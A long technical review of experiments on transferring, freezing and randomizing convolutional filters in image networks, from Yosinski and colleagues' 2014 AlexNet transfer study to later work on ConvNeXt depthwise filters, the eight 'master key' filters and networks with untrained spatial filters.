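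### Random first layers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Deep networks do not seem to need the usual profile to recognize objects. Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer of VGG networks and trained the remaining layers on CIFAR-10. The shallower networks did somewhat worse than fully trained ones, but the deep networks did almost as well. This was also true on the training images, so reduced overfitting alone does not explain the result. The later layers evidently learned to compensate for the random filters.

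On ImageNet, however, Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014 that AlexNet's accuracy fell quickly when its lower layers, starting with the first, were frozen at random weights. They warned that other settings might work much better. Still, the two results differ enough to need an explanation.

Filter size probably accounts for part of the difference. VGG's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 27 numbers. Even random filters then lose nothing except what is removed when negative values are set to zero, because later layers can build any filter they need as a weighted sum of the random ones. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters to 11×11 colour patches, which contain 363 numbers. Its 96 outputs per patch cannot preserve all 363, so the choice of filters matters. AlexNet also moves its filters four pixels at a time, which leaves fewer overlapping patches to make up for the loss.

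In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) studied this kind of recombination by using fixed random spatial filters in every layer. In some networks, the spatial filters are followed by pointwise filters, which mix the channels at a single location, and these remained trainable. On ImageNet, those networks lost 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNet-18, which has no pointwise filters in that position, lost 35. Replacing the large filters in a network's first layer with smaller ones reduced the drop in accuracy.

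They then added pointwise filters to a variant of ResNet-18 whose spatial filters are no larger than 3×3. When all its spatial filters were random, the network reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet without the additions and 72.5% with 64 times as many random filters to combine. With ordinary training, it reached 72.6%. A network therefore does not need learned spatial filters for ImageNet if it can combine enough random ones.

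A network has more chances to compensate for a random layer when there are more trained layers above it, as in the deeper VGG networks, and fewer when more of its layers are random. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compared small networks on CIFAR-10 whose convolutional layers were either all random or all trained. With one convolutional layer, accuracy was 66.5% with random filters and 68.1% with learned ones. With three, it was 74.8% and 89.3%. This helps explain why AlexNet did worse with each additional random layer, but not why it did worse when only the first was random.

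The datasets may matter as well, because CIFAR-10 images are so small that learned filters have less advantage over random ones. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10 showed patches of contrasting colours and hardly any stripes. They averaged 1.99 on a score of how strongly a filter concentrates on one frequency, as Gabor filters do. Random filters averaged 1.73, and the two ranges overlapped widely. Freezing random filters on CIFAR-10 therefore loses little edge detection. Edge filters are probably more useful on larger photographs.

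Even so, a network can do well on ImageNet without learning its first layers, if they are designed sensibly. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) describes a network that replaces the early layers with fixed wavelets, mathematical patterns closely related to Gabor functions. Its top five guesses missed the correct class for 11.4% of images, compared with 11.1% for a fully trained ResNet-18. In *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) matched the larger ResNet-50 with a simpler fixed transform.

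Filter size and the ability to recombine filters seem to matter more than the choice of photographs, but none of these experiments changed one factor at a time. Training a deep VGG network on ImageNet with its first layer frozen at random weights would help separate these factors.

### Whitening as a head start

A first layer could affect how long training takes even if it makes no difference to the final accuracy. In the worked example, the weak component learns a hundred times more slowly than the strong one, and a much larger step size would make the strong one unstable. A layer that receives whitened inputs avoids this problem because all the input components are equally strong and can be learned at the same rate.

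In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) used this to speed up training. He calculated the 12 principal components of 2×2 colour patches in CIFAR-10, scaled them to whiten their outputs, and used them and their negatives as 24 first-layer filters, which he kept fixed during training. The calculation needs no labels. With this whitening layer, a seven-layer network reached 94% accuracy in 21 passes through the training images, compared with 45 for the same network with an ordinary first layer.

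Second-order statistics alone can thus more than halve training time, at least for a small network on small images. An animal network's partly whitened first layer might give a landscape network some of the same benefit, but a whitening layer calculated from the landscape photographs could provide it without pretraining.

### Beyond the first layer

The formula applies only to the first layer, whose inputs are pixels with fixed statistics. Every later layer receives the outputs of earlier filters, with negative values set to zero, and the statistics of those outputs change as the filters train.

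Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of later layers directly, starting with the spatial patterns within filters. From the second layer up, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet used nearly the same small set of patterns, even when the ImageNet labels were random. The spatial patterns in later layers therefore also depend little on the meaning of the labels.

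The weights that mix channels behaved differently. Guth and Ménard compared them in networks whose spatial patterns were fixed in advance. Because the order of channels is arbitrary, they rotated the outputs of one network's layers to match the other's as closely as possible. Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is about the most that two samples of the same weights could reach. Networks trained on true labels for different sets of classes were much more alike over a range of layers, though the similarity decreased towards the top.

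These networks were trained on images of only 32×32 pixels, so the result may not hold for larger photographs. But it suggests that training on real labels leads different networks to combine channels in similar ways, and that pixel statistics alone do not produce this similarity. The combinations might represent textures and outlines found in most photographs, or parts of objects. Comparing the networks' weights cannot show which, or how much a new network would gain from copying those weights.

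## Moving layers between man-made and natural classes: the 2014 experiment

The most direct way to test how useful copied layers are is to train a network that contains them and measure its accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues did this in 2014 for every layer of AlexNet except the last. Later researchers have often used their method or disputed their conclusions.

### Copying one to seven layers

Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves of 500, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained one AlexNet on each half. The halves share no classes, but their subjects are similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets six or seven on average.

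AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every output of the layer below. Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers into a new network and trained it on the target half. They ran four versions of this procedure for each n from 1 to 7.

| Copied layers first trained on | In the new network | What the version tests |
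|---|---|---|
| Source half | Frozen | How well the source's features serve the target as they are |
| Source half | Fine-tuned | Whether they are a better starting point than random weights |
| Target half | Frozen | How much accuracy is lost just by freezing layers and retraining the rest |
| Target half | Fine-tuned | How much a second round of training adds |

Each network trained for 450,000 steps, with 256 photographs per step, which took about nine and a half days on one graphics processor. For one source and one target, four versions at each of seven depths make 28 networks, or about 266 days of computing.

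### Why the experiment needs a self-transfer control

Freezing the source's layers could lower accuracy for two reasons. Their features may suit the source's classes better than the target's, and freezing separates layers that had trained together, which could lower accuracy even if the features were perfectly suitable. The self-transfer control measures the second effect separately by freezing layers from a network trained on the target itself. These layers have already learned from the target's photographs and classes, so any loss must come from freezing and retraining.

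The total loss then splits into two parts:

base − transfer = (base − self-transfer) + (self-transfer − transfer)

Suppose an ordinary base network reaches 62%, the self-transfer network 59% and the transfer network 58%. Freezing and retraining account for 3 of the 4 lost points, and unsuitable features account for 1. Without the self-transfer network as a control, we would attribute all 4 points to unsuitable features.

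In the experiment, the base networks averaged 62.5% accuracy. Self-transfer networks with one or two frozen layers did just as well. Accuracy was lower with three, four or five frozen layers, most clearly with four and five, and nearly recovered with six or seven.

The dip in the middle is odd because putting the original upper layers back on top of the frozen ones would restore the base network and its accuracy. The frozen features therefore contain enough information, but the second round of training failed to find upper layers that used it as well. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers had come to depend on one another in ways that training could find only while both layers were free to change. They suggest that the problem fades near the top because there is less to relearn. With seven frozen layers, only the final layer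 has to train, and its loss has no local minima where training could get stuck.

### How fragile the middle layers are

*Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for co-adaptation. During ordinary training, the upper layers adjust to the features they receive, however tangled, and the lower layers adjust to the current state of the upper ones. The classes can end up arranged in a complicated way that suits one particular classifier, and a new classifier may not find the same way of separating them.

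To prevent co-adaptation, they trained the lower layers with many successive temporary classifiers, each fitted to a small batch of images, so that the features could not adapt to any one classifier. On the CIFAR datasets, a new classifier then did well even when trained on a single image per class. Co-adaptation is therefore avoidable, at least on these datasets, but this doesn't prove that it caused the dip in AlexNet's performance.

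Other evidence suggests that middle layers are less specific to their own network than the word "fragile" implies. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a thin layer between them, which mixed channels at each location. For pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization, error on CIFAR-10 rose by at most about 3 percentage points, wherever they joined the networks. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on different photographs. Joining an untrained lower part to a trained upper part worked badly, so the thin layer alone does not explain the small rise in error.

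These results are compatible with the 2014 dip. Stitching uses upper layers that already work and only has to line up the channels, while self-transfer has to learn several upper layers from scratch. But Bansal and colleagues also trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. This network came within 2 points of the original, although its middle layers had to fit frozen layers on both sides. Losses from co-adaptation may depend a good deal on the network and how it trains. Most of the stitching experiments used ResNets, which are easier to train than AlexNet.

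### Similar halves and dissimilar halves

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly between the random halves. Freezing the third layer as well reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing the fourth and later layers reduced it more. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 8 points. Yosinski and colleagues conclude from the self-transfer results that co-adaptation caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and that features too specific to the source caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

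Yosinski and colleagues then split ImageNet into two halves whose subjects were as different as the dataset allowed. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, where 522 of the 1,000 classes fall under "artifact" and 410 under "organism". The researchers placed the remaining 68 by hand, grouping pizza and traffic lights with the man-made classes, and strawberries and volcanoes with the natural ones. This gave 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones. When a reviewer objected that the split was a manual decision, the researchers replied that "artifact" and "organism" were the only two large groups in the hierarchy that did not overlap.

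Transferring seven frozen layers between the man-made and natural halves lowered accuracy by 25 points, about three times the drop between random halves. The difference between the two drops grew with the number of copied layers. Since the network design and training procedure were the same, the extra drop must come from differences between the two sets of photographs and classes.

The 2014 paper reports no self-transfer networks for this split, so the cause of the losses in the middle layers is uncertain. But at layer 7, the self-transfer control for the random halves lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that most of the 25-point loss comes from features unsuited to the new classes.

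The drop in accuracy shows that the upper layers are specific to their source, but not in what way. All 118 dog classes are in the natural half. A network trained on man-made things never has to tell one breed from another, so training does little to make its upper layers keep the details that distinguish breeds. Accuracy would fall whether those details were parts of animals, such as ears and muzzles, or only textures, such as fur.

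### Random layers in AlexNet

Even features from the dissimilar half were much better than random ones. With three or more frozen random layers, AlexNet's accuracy was close to chance.

This was surprising, because random filters had worked well in smaller networks. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2009 experiment by Jarrett and colleagues in which a single layer of random filters with pooling reached 53% accuracy on Caltech-101, a small dataset of object images. Training the filters raised accuracy only to 54.2%.

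Saxe and colleagues explain this with a theorem about units that apply one filter at every position in a region, square the outputs and add them up. If the filter wraps around at the region's edges, the unit's output is, apart from a constant factor,

p = Σₖ Fₖ² Xₖ²

Here Fₖ is the strength of wave k in the filter, and Xₖ is its strength in the image. If a filter has strengths 1, 3 and 2 at three frequencies, and each image's squared strengths add up to 1, then an image containing only the second wave gives 9, while an equal mixture of the three gives (1 + 9 + 4)/3, or about 4.7. The strongest response always comes from a pure wave at the filter's strongest frequency. The formula doesn't include the wave's position, so sliding the stripes sideways doesn't change the response. A random filter combined with pooling therefore responds most strongly to stripes of a certain width and angle, much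 as a Gabor filter does. Saxe and colleagues also show that this is still nearly true without the wrapping.

AlexNet instead pools by keeping the largest value, and the theorem covers only one layer. Yosinski and colleagues list further differences from the 2009 networks, including the number and size of the layers. They also suggest that trained filters may have overfitted on the small Caltech dataset, which would make random ones look better. To see whether AlexNet overfits on ImageNet, they trained it on reduced versions of the dataset. Its accuracy was 54.1% with up to 1,000 photographs per class and 55.2% with the full dataset, which has up to 1,300 per class. Because the extra photographs raised accuracy so little, they concluded that overfitting was slight.

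The near-chance scores do not show that three random layers destroy the information in an image. Yosinski and colleagues note that the training loss did not converge in that network. AlexNet also scored at chance level when they trained all its layers on 5 to 100 photographs per class, so this set-up could fail for other reasons.

A simpler test avoids the difficulty of training several layers on top of random ones by training only a linear classifier on the outputs of a single layer. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) lists the ImageNet accuracy of such classifiers for AlexNet, where chance is 0.1%. The third layer gave 17.4% with random weights, in a slightly larger version of the network, and 44.2% with normal training. The gap was much smaller in the first layer, which gave 15.6% with random weights and 19.3% with trained ones.

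Learned layers are clearly better than random ones in AlexNet, but the 2014 comparison exaggerates the difference from the third layer up. It also provides little evidence about networks with trainable pointwise filters, which Gavrikov and Keuper found could make good use of random spatial filters.

### A small gain after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the copied layers eliminated the losses in accuracy. Self-transfer networks then did about as well as the base networks, and networks with layers copied from training on the other random half of the classes did slightly better.

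| Number of layers copied | Gain over base, in points | Gain over fine-tuned self-transfer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 to 7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 to 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Longer training does not explain the gain, because the transfer networks also beat the fine-tuned self-transfer networks, which had two rounds of 450,000 steps on the target half. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that training on the source photographs still has an effect after retraining and improves the network's accuracy on new images. The target half was large, so pretraining was not making up for a lack of target data, as it usually does.

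If the gain came from upper-layer content, copying only one or two layers should bring little benefit. Assuming that each depth counts equally, the averages in the table imply a gain over fine-tuned self-transfer of roughly (7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4)/2 = 1.4 points when only one or two layers are copied, close to the 1.7 points for five or more. Measured against the base networks, the same calculation gives about 1.1 points, compared with 2.1. Lower layers seem to provide at least half of the gain, but the exact share is uncertain because the figures are rounded and rest on few runs.

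Yosinski and colleagues reported fine-tuned networks only for the random halves. The experiment therefore does not show whether fine-tuning a network trained on man-made things would also give a lasting gain on natural ones, although engineers would normally fine-tune.

### What "general" means here

Yosinski and colleagues define a layer's generality as the extent to which its features can be used for another task, so it always depends on the target. A fur detector would count as general between two random halves of the classes if both contained dogs, but as much less general if the target were furniture. Even perfect transfer does not show what a layer represents, because a layer that passed on its input unchanged would transfer perfectly without having learned anything.

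An alternative to transfer experiments is to compare the outputs of two networks' layers directly. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) describes this approach for a family of related mathematical problems, where transfer experiments would have taken too much computing. The comparison does not depend on one chosen target, but it cannot show whether the shared features are useful.

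Each step from n to n + 1 also freezes more of the network, so the accuracy at layer 7 reflects all seven frozen layers, not just the seventh. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues repeated the experiment on some newer networks and found much smaller losses. They also tried freezing from the top down, and they argue that, by the reasoning of 2014, their results would make the late layers general and the early ones specialized. The objection about the number of frozen layers is weaker for the random halves, where the self-transfer control froze just as many layers and lost little accuracy at layers 6 and 7.

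### Few landscapes and few runs

The man-made/natural split does not test a move from animals to landscapes, because both are on the natural side, although it is often the closest thing to evidence about moving between distant subjects. WordNet puts 398 of the 449 natural classes under "animal". Only ten are landscapes: alp, cliff, coral reef, geyser, lakeside, promontory, sandbar, seashore, valley and volcano. All ten were among the classes placed by hand. The random halves each contain some animals and some landscapes.

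The ten landscape classes also hardly affect the scores. ImageNet has the same number of test photographs for each class, so a network that got every landscape wrong would lose at most 10/449, or 2.2 percentage points, of accuracy on the natural half. A proper test could use the 398 animal classes as the source and the landscape classes, with roughly 13,000 training photographs, as the target.

Both halves also come from one collection of photographs. Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016), in *Neural Dataset Generality*, criticized the study for this and argued that generality is a property of datasets as well as layers. They divided the accuracy of a network pretrained on one dataset by the accuracy of the same network trained from random initialization, and calculated this ratio in both directions. They expected rotated handwritten digits, for example, to be a better source for upright digits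 than the reverse, because rotated digits contain edges at more angles.

The study also had few runs, with only four random splits in the main experiment. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that they had few results for each layer, which is why they averaged the fine-tuning gains over several depths. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance, but the large losses at layers 6 and 7 are unlikely to be, since they grew steadily with the number of copied layers.

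Finally, Yosinski and colleagues reported accuracies only at the end of training, so their results don't show whether a network with layers from the other half reached 62.5% after a small fraction of the 450,000 steps or needed nearly all of them.

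## The same experiment on newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, and some later networks lose much less accuracy when their layers are frozen. In a 2025 AAAI paper, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made/natural transplant on several of these networks. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on man-made things, froze all 49 of its convolutional layers, and trained only a new classifier for natural classes. It kept 92.5% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained entirely on natural classes. If ordinary training gave 80%, the transplanted network would score 74%.

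The master key filters hypothesis is that some sets of filters suit any visual data, and that networks tend to learn them whatever the dataset, task or design. If this is right, the higher layers are general too, and a network for landscapes could reuse nearly all the filters from a network trained on animals.

### Freezing complete layers in ResNets

Only the classifier has to be trained here, as with AlexNet's seven frozen layers, so co-adaptation should account for almost none of the missing 7.5%. Nearly all of it must therefore come from features that suit man-made things better than natural ones. By the same reasoning, most of what the upper layers of ResNet-50 compute is useful for both kinds of things.

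The ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers did well, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less of their accuracy and came close to AlexNet's poor result. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts in ResNets do not explain the improvement, since the small versions have them too. They also argue that if specialized upper layers were inherent to convolutional networks, the deeper and more accurate networks should be more specialized, not less.

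However, the three deepest ResNets also pass more features to the classifier, 2,048 compared with 512 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. A new classifier with four times as many features to combine has a better chance of finding useful ones, even if each feature is just as specialized. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet's seventh layer has 4,096 outputs and transferred badly.

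Babaiee and colleagues also froze ResNet-18 from the top down, and used this reversed test to challenge the idea that upper layers are specialized. But both orders of freezing end with the same fully frozen network, so the final loss must be the same. The layers frozen last look responsible for that loss, whether they are the upper or the lower ones. In the reversed test, retraining the lower layers also changes what the frozen upper units respond to. Because the test preserves the upper layers' weights but not their features, it cannot show that those features are general.

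### Depthwise and pointwise weights

The most striking result comes from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network from 2022. An ordinary convolutional layer filters and mixes channels in one step, using a different filter for every pair of input and output channels. ConvNeXt uses two steps. Depthwise weights apply a single filter to each channel, and pointwise weights then mix the channels at each location.

For a layer with C channels and k×k filters, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, give the number of weights as k²C² for the ordinary design and k²C + C² for the separated one. With 384 channels and 7×7 filters, these are:

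- Ordinary layer: 49 × 384 × 384 = 7,225,344 weights
- Depthwise weights: 49 × 384 = 18,816
- Pointwise weights: 384 × 384 = 147,456

ConvNeXt uses more pointwise weights than this because each block expands its channels fourfold and then reduces them again. A block with 384 channels has 1,179,648 pointwise weights. Across all 18 blocks of ConvNeXt-Tiny, the depthwise filters make up only about 1.2% of the weights.

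Babaiee and colleagues copied and froze only these depthwise filters, then trained the pointwise weights from random initialization on the natural classes. Accuracy did not fall, even when they froze the filters in all 18 blocks. In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, freezing a layer fixed all its weights, including those that mix channels.

The difference matters because the feature a filter detects depends on the channel it is applied to, so copying the filter does not copy the feature. Suppose a deep layer receives one channel that is high on fur and another that is high on sky. At a vertical boundary with sky on the left and fur on the right, each row of the fur channel might be (0, 0, 1) and each row of the sky channel (1, 1, 0). A 3×3 filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) gives 3 on the fur channel and −3 on the sky channel. A pointwise unit with weights 1 and −1 then gives 6, so it detects the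 outline of an animal against the sky. If the two channels responded to rock and water instead, the same filter and pointwise weights would detect a shoreline.

### Shuffled and repeated filters

Babaiee and colleagues tried two more drastic versions of the ConvNeXt-Tiny transplant. In one, they shuffled the copied filters at random across all layers. In the other, they kept only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network.

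| Frozen depthwise filters | Accuracy on natural classes |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.9% |
| All copied, in their original layers | 86.9% |
| All copied, shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| First three layers only, repeated | 86.9% |

This is good evidence that deep depthwise filters are not specialized. Filters from the top of the network work about as well near the bottom, and early filters can replace late ones with no measurable loss in performance. It also means that the depthwise filters can hold very little of what distinguishes an upper layer from a lower one. If ConvNeXt-Tiny learned to recognize wheels or windows in its upper layers, that knowledge must be mainly in the pointwise weights, which the experiment discarded.

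### From food to pets

To test transfer between more distant subjects, Babaiee and colleagues trained a smaller network, ConvNeXt-Femto, on six datasets and exchanged depthwise filters between every pair. They also copied filters from a network trained on ImageNet. Each network trained for 300 passes through its dataset, and self-transfer networks served as the control.

The effect was largest on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Ordinary training gave 36.3% accuracy, while the self-transfer control reached 52.4%. Filters learned on photographs of food raised accuracy by another 9.5 points.

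| Source of the frozen filters | Training images in the source | Accuracy on pets |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2% |
| Pets (self-transfer) | 4,000 | 52.4% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 50,000 | 63.9% |
| Food | 75,000 | 61.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0% |

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger source datasets give better filters, regardless of subject. This is broadly true across all their datasets. For example, filters from the network trained on pets, a small dataset, lowered accuracy on food by 9.1 points. But size alone does not explain the order in the table, where ImageNet does worse than four much smaller datasets.

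The ImageNet result is also hard to explain if the filters encode what the images show. ImageNet has many classes of dogs, yet its filters helped less with cats and dogs than those learned from plates of food or from drawings. More likely, a few thousand pet photographs are too few for a network to learn good spatial filters, but it can learn them from many other kinds of pictures. On CIFAR-10, which has enough images, filters from any other dataset came within 1.3 points of self-transfer.

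Deeper filters showed no sign of specialization either. As Babaiee and colleagues copied more layers from the food network, accuracy on pets rose until about the eighth layer and then stayed level. Even filters from HorNet-Tiny, a network with quite different blocks, worked. After it was trained on food, its filters raised accuracy on pets to 55.5%.

The researchers then froze the pointwise weights and trained everything else. Even in self-transfer, accuracy was much lower than with ordinary training, at 63.6% instead of 87.6% on food and 47.7% instead of 66.6% on sketches. They describe the losses as consistent, but accuracy on pets was higher than with ordinary training, at 43.6% instead of 36.3%.

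Self-transfer networks also had these losses, so Babaiee and colleagues rightly don't conclude that pointwise weights are specialized. The cause is more likely co-adaptation, because the new depthwise filters have to fit mixing weights that were trained with different filters. The filters learned in these runs were also unusually noisy, which suggests that training converged poorly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how well channel mixing transfers.

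### Eight filters for a whole network

If depthwise filters are so interchangeable, a network may need only a few kinds. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) reduced the thousands of filters in trained networks to eight.

They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each 7×7 filter by a single number between 0 and 1. Fifty evenly spaced numbers, turned back into filters, gave them a set of candidates. They then replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a later version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, with its closest match of the form

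a · f + b

Here f is a candidate, a rescales it, and b adds the same amount to every weight. For example, a filter with rows (1, 3, 5) is 2 × (−1, 0, 1) + 3, so it counts as the same pattern as the vertical-edge filter.

Next, they removed candidate filters one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They added four close variants of each of these ten and repeated the search, which ended with eight filters. A separate search on a smaller network gave a similar set.

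The table shows ImageNet accuracy after they put these eight filters into trained networks without further training. The last column is for networks trained with the eight filters frozen from the start.

| Network | Learned filters | Original accuracy | Eight filters swapped in | Trained with the eight frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
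| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | not reported |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | not reported |

With eight random filters instead, every network's accuracy was 1% or less. This comparison shows that the eight filters resemble the learned ones, but not that a network needs them, because the rest of each network had trained with the original filters and could not adjust to random ones.

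The eight filters also did well on small datasets. With them, ConvNeXt-Femto reached 66.4% on pets, more than with filters from any source in the earlier experiment, and 77.7% on flowers, compared with 73.2% for filters copied from ImageNet. The eight filters still derive from networks pretrained on ImageNet, but they contain only 392 numbers in total, which leaves hardly any room for knowledge about dog breeds or flower species.

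### Smoothing and differences

The eight filters are simple. Four roughly compute the difference between neighbouring pixels, one in each direction. Two are broader edge filters, one for vertical and one for horizontal edges. The seventh sharpens the image slightly, and the eighth blurs it.

Lindeberg and colleagues replaced all eight with idealized versions based on the Gaussian function

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

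This function is a smooth bump whose width depends on σ, and it serves as the blurring filter. Its horizontal slope is −x · G(x, y), up to a constant factor. With σ = 1 and y = 0, the slope is 0.61 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and −0.61 at x = 1. These values form the vertical-edge filter again, with light and dark reversed.

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, when trained with these idealized filters frozen, compared with 82.7% for the eight extracted filters and 82.8% for ordinary training. Swapping the idealized filters into a trained network without retraining gave only 65.7%, so the idealized shapes differ enough from the learned ones that the other weights need to adapt.

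The set contains no diagonal edge filters, but Lindeberg and colleagues point out that mixing can make up for this. If Dₓ and Dᵧ are the slopes in the horizontal and vertical directions, the slope at any angle φ is

D = cos φ · Dₓ + sin φ · Dᵧ

For a 45° edge, both weights are 0.71. In ConvNeXt, the two filters act on different channels, so this works only approximately, and only if those channels contain similar patterns.

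Nearly two thirds of the network's filters, 4,176 of 6,624, were blurring filters, which don't respond to any particular direction or shape. The upper layers of such a network can tell a terrier from a spaniel only because of how they combine channels.

However, the 82.5% result relied on trained networks as well as a formula. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight filters each channel should get, and they started the remaining weights from a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. A stricter test would choose the filters without using a trained network.

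### Networks with untrained spatial filters

If frozen random filters work as well as copied ones, a successful transplant does not show that the copied filters contain anything learned. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) divided the weights of ResNets into depthwise (spatial) and pointwise (channel-mixing) parts and trained only one part, leaving the other at its random values. They did the same with ConvMixer, a simple network that already separates the two. Networks that learned only channel mixing came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, while those that learned only spatial filters did far worse.

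Part of that difference arises because the pointwise part has many more weights to train. The spatial filters still can't be entirely arbitrary. Accuracy fell considerably when every channel had the same nine random filters, and fell further when the filters only averaged their patch. The networks failed almost completely when the filters passed on a single pixel unchanged. A network evidently needs some variety of spatial patterns to mix, but it doesn't have to learn them.

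Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion with networks that combined many random filters. On CIFAR-100, a network that combined 128 times as many filters, all random and frozen, scored 61.3%, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary trained network. But random filters did worse relative to trained ones as filter size increased. Large trained filters have most of their variation near the centre, while random filters vary equally everywhere, even when combined.

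ConvNeXt's filters are 7×7, so this weakness should affect it. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, tested ConvNeXt-Tiny itself, along with other networks. They froze two kinds of random filters, one with independent weights and the other drawn from a formula that makes neighbouring weights similar and gives those near the centre the most variation. The width of the pattern depends on the layer:

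σ(d) = σ₀ + v·d + ½a·d²

Here d runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last. With σ₀ = 0.15, v = 0.25 and a = 1, σ rises from 0.15 to 0.9, so deeper filters are more spread out. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50 passes through the training images, for the better of two settings of the formula.

| Network | Ordinary training | Frozen, independent random weights | Frozen, random weights from the formula |
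|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.0% | 64.2% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 70.0% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvMixer, 12 layers | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| ConvMixer, 32 layers | 72.2% | 64.9% | 73.1% |

The ConvMixers in the table have 512 and 1,024 channels respectively. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost nearly 12 points with ordinary random filters, so the shape of the filters matters. It lost less than one point with filters from the formula, although none of those filters had been trained on photographs. Trockman and colleagues based the formula on the filters of trained networks, however, and tuned its three settings on ImageNet. Three settings could describe how spread out good filters are, but they are too few to describe what animals or coastlines look like.

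That greatly limits what we can conclude from the ConvNeXt-Tiny transplant. Copying filters from man-made things to natural ones did not reduce performance, but untrained filters would have reduced it very little. Learned filters do have some advantage in smaller networks, such as ConvNeXt-Atto, where the formula fell 5.5 points short.

The formula can also speed up training, an effect the transplant experiments did not measure. Trockman and colleagues used it to initialize a 16-layer ConvMixer, then let the filters train as usual. The network reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about half as many passes through the training data as with ordinary random filters. Copying filters from a trained network also helped, but starting from the formula took about a quarter fewer passes than copying. For spatial filters at least, pretraining may save time mainly by supplying suitable general shapes.

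### Specific features from fixed edge filters

Filters chosen by hand give the clearest evidence that networks can share filters without sharing features. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) replaced the spatial filters in every layer of a ResNet-18 with the same 16 edge filters, each 3×3, and trained only the channel mixing. This reduced the number of weights from 11.23 million to 1.46 million.

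It scored 65.6% on Caltech-101, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary ResNet-18, and 80.7% on flowers, compared with 73.4%. It also did slightly better on aircraft models. It did worse on CIFAR-10 and birds (53.0% compared with 58.5% on birds), and about the same on cars. The advantage on flowers depended partly on an extra blurring step that preserves fine detail when the network shrinks its feature maps. Without that step, the network scored 72.4% on flowers.

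Edge filters were better than random ones on flowers, and training the filters made little difference in either case. With 16 frozen random filters, accuracy was 74.0%, and training them raised it to 74.5%. When the network started from edge filters and trained them, accuracy was 80.1%, about the same as with frozen edge filters.

Linse and colleagues then synthesized images that strongly excited individual units. Lower layers produced repetitive textures. In higher layers, the network trained on flowers produced leaves and blossoms, while the one trained on Caltech-101 produced more rectangular shapes and whole objects. The image for its cougar class was a head with two eyes and ears. The researchers picked these images by hand, so they do not show how common such units are. But the two networks had identical spatial filters in every layer, so any difference in their features must come from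 channel mixing.

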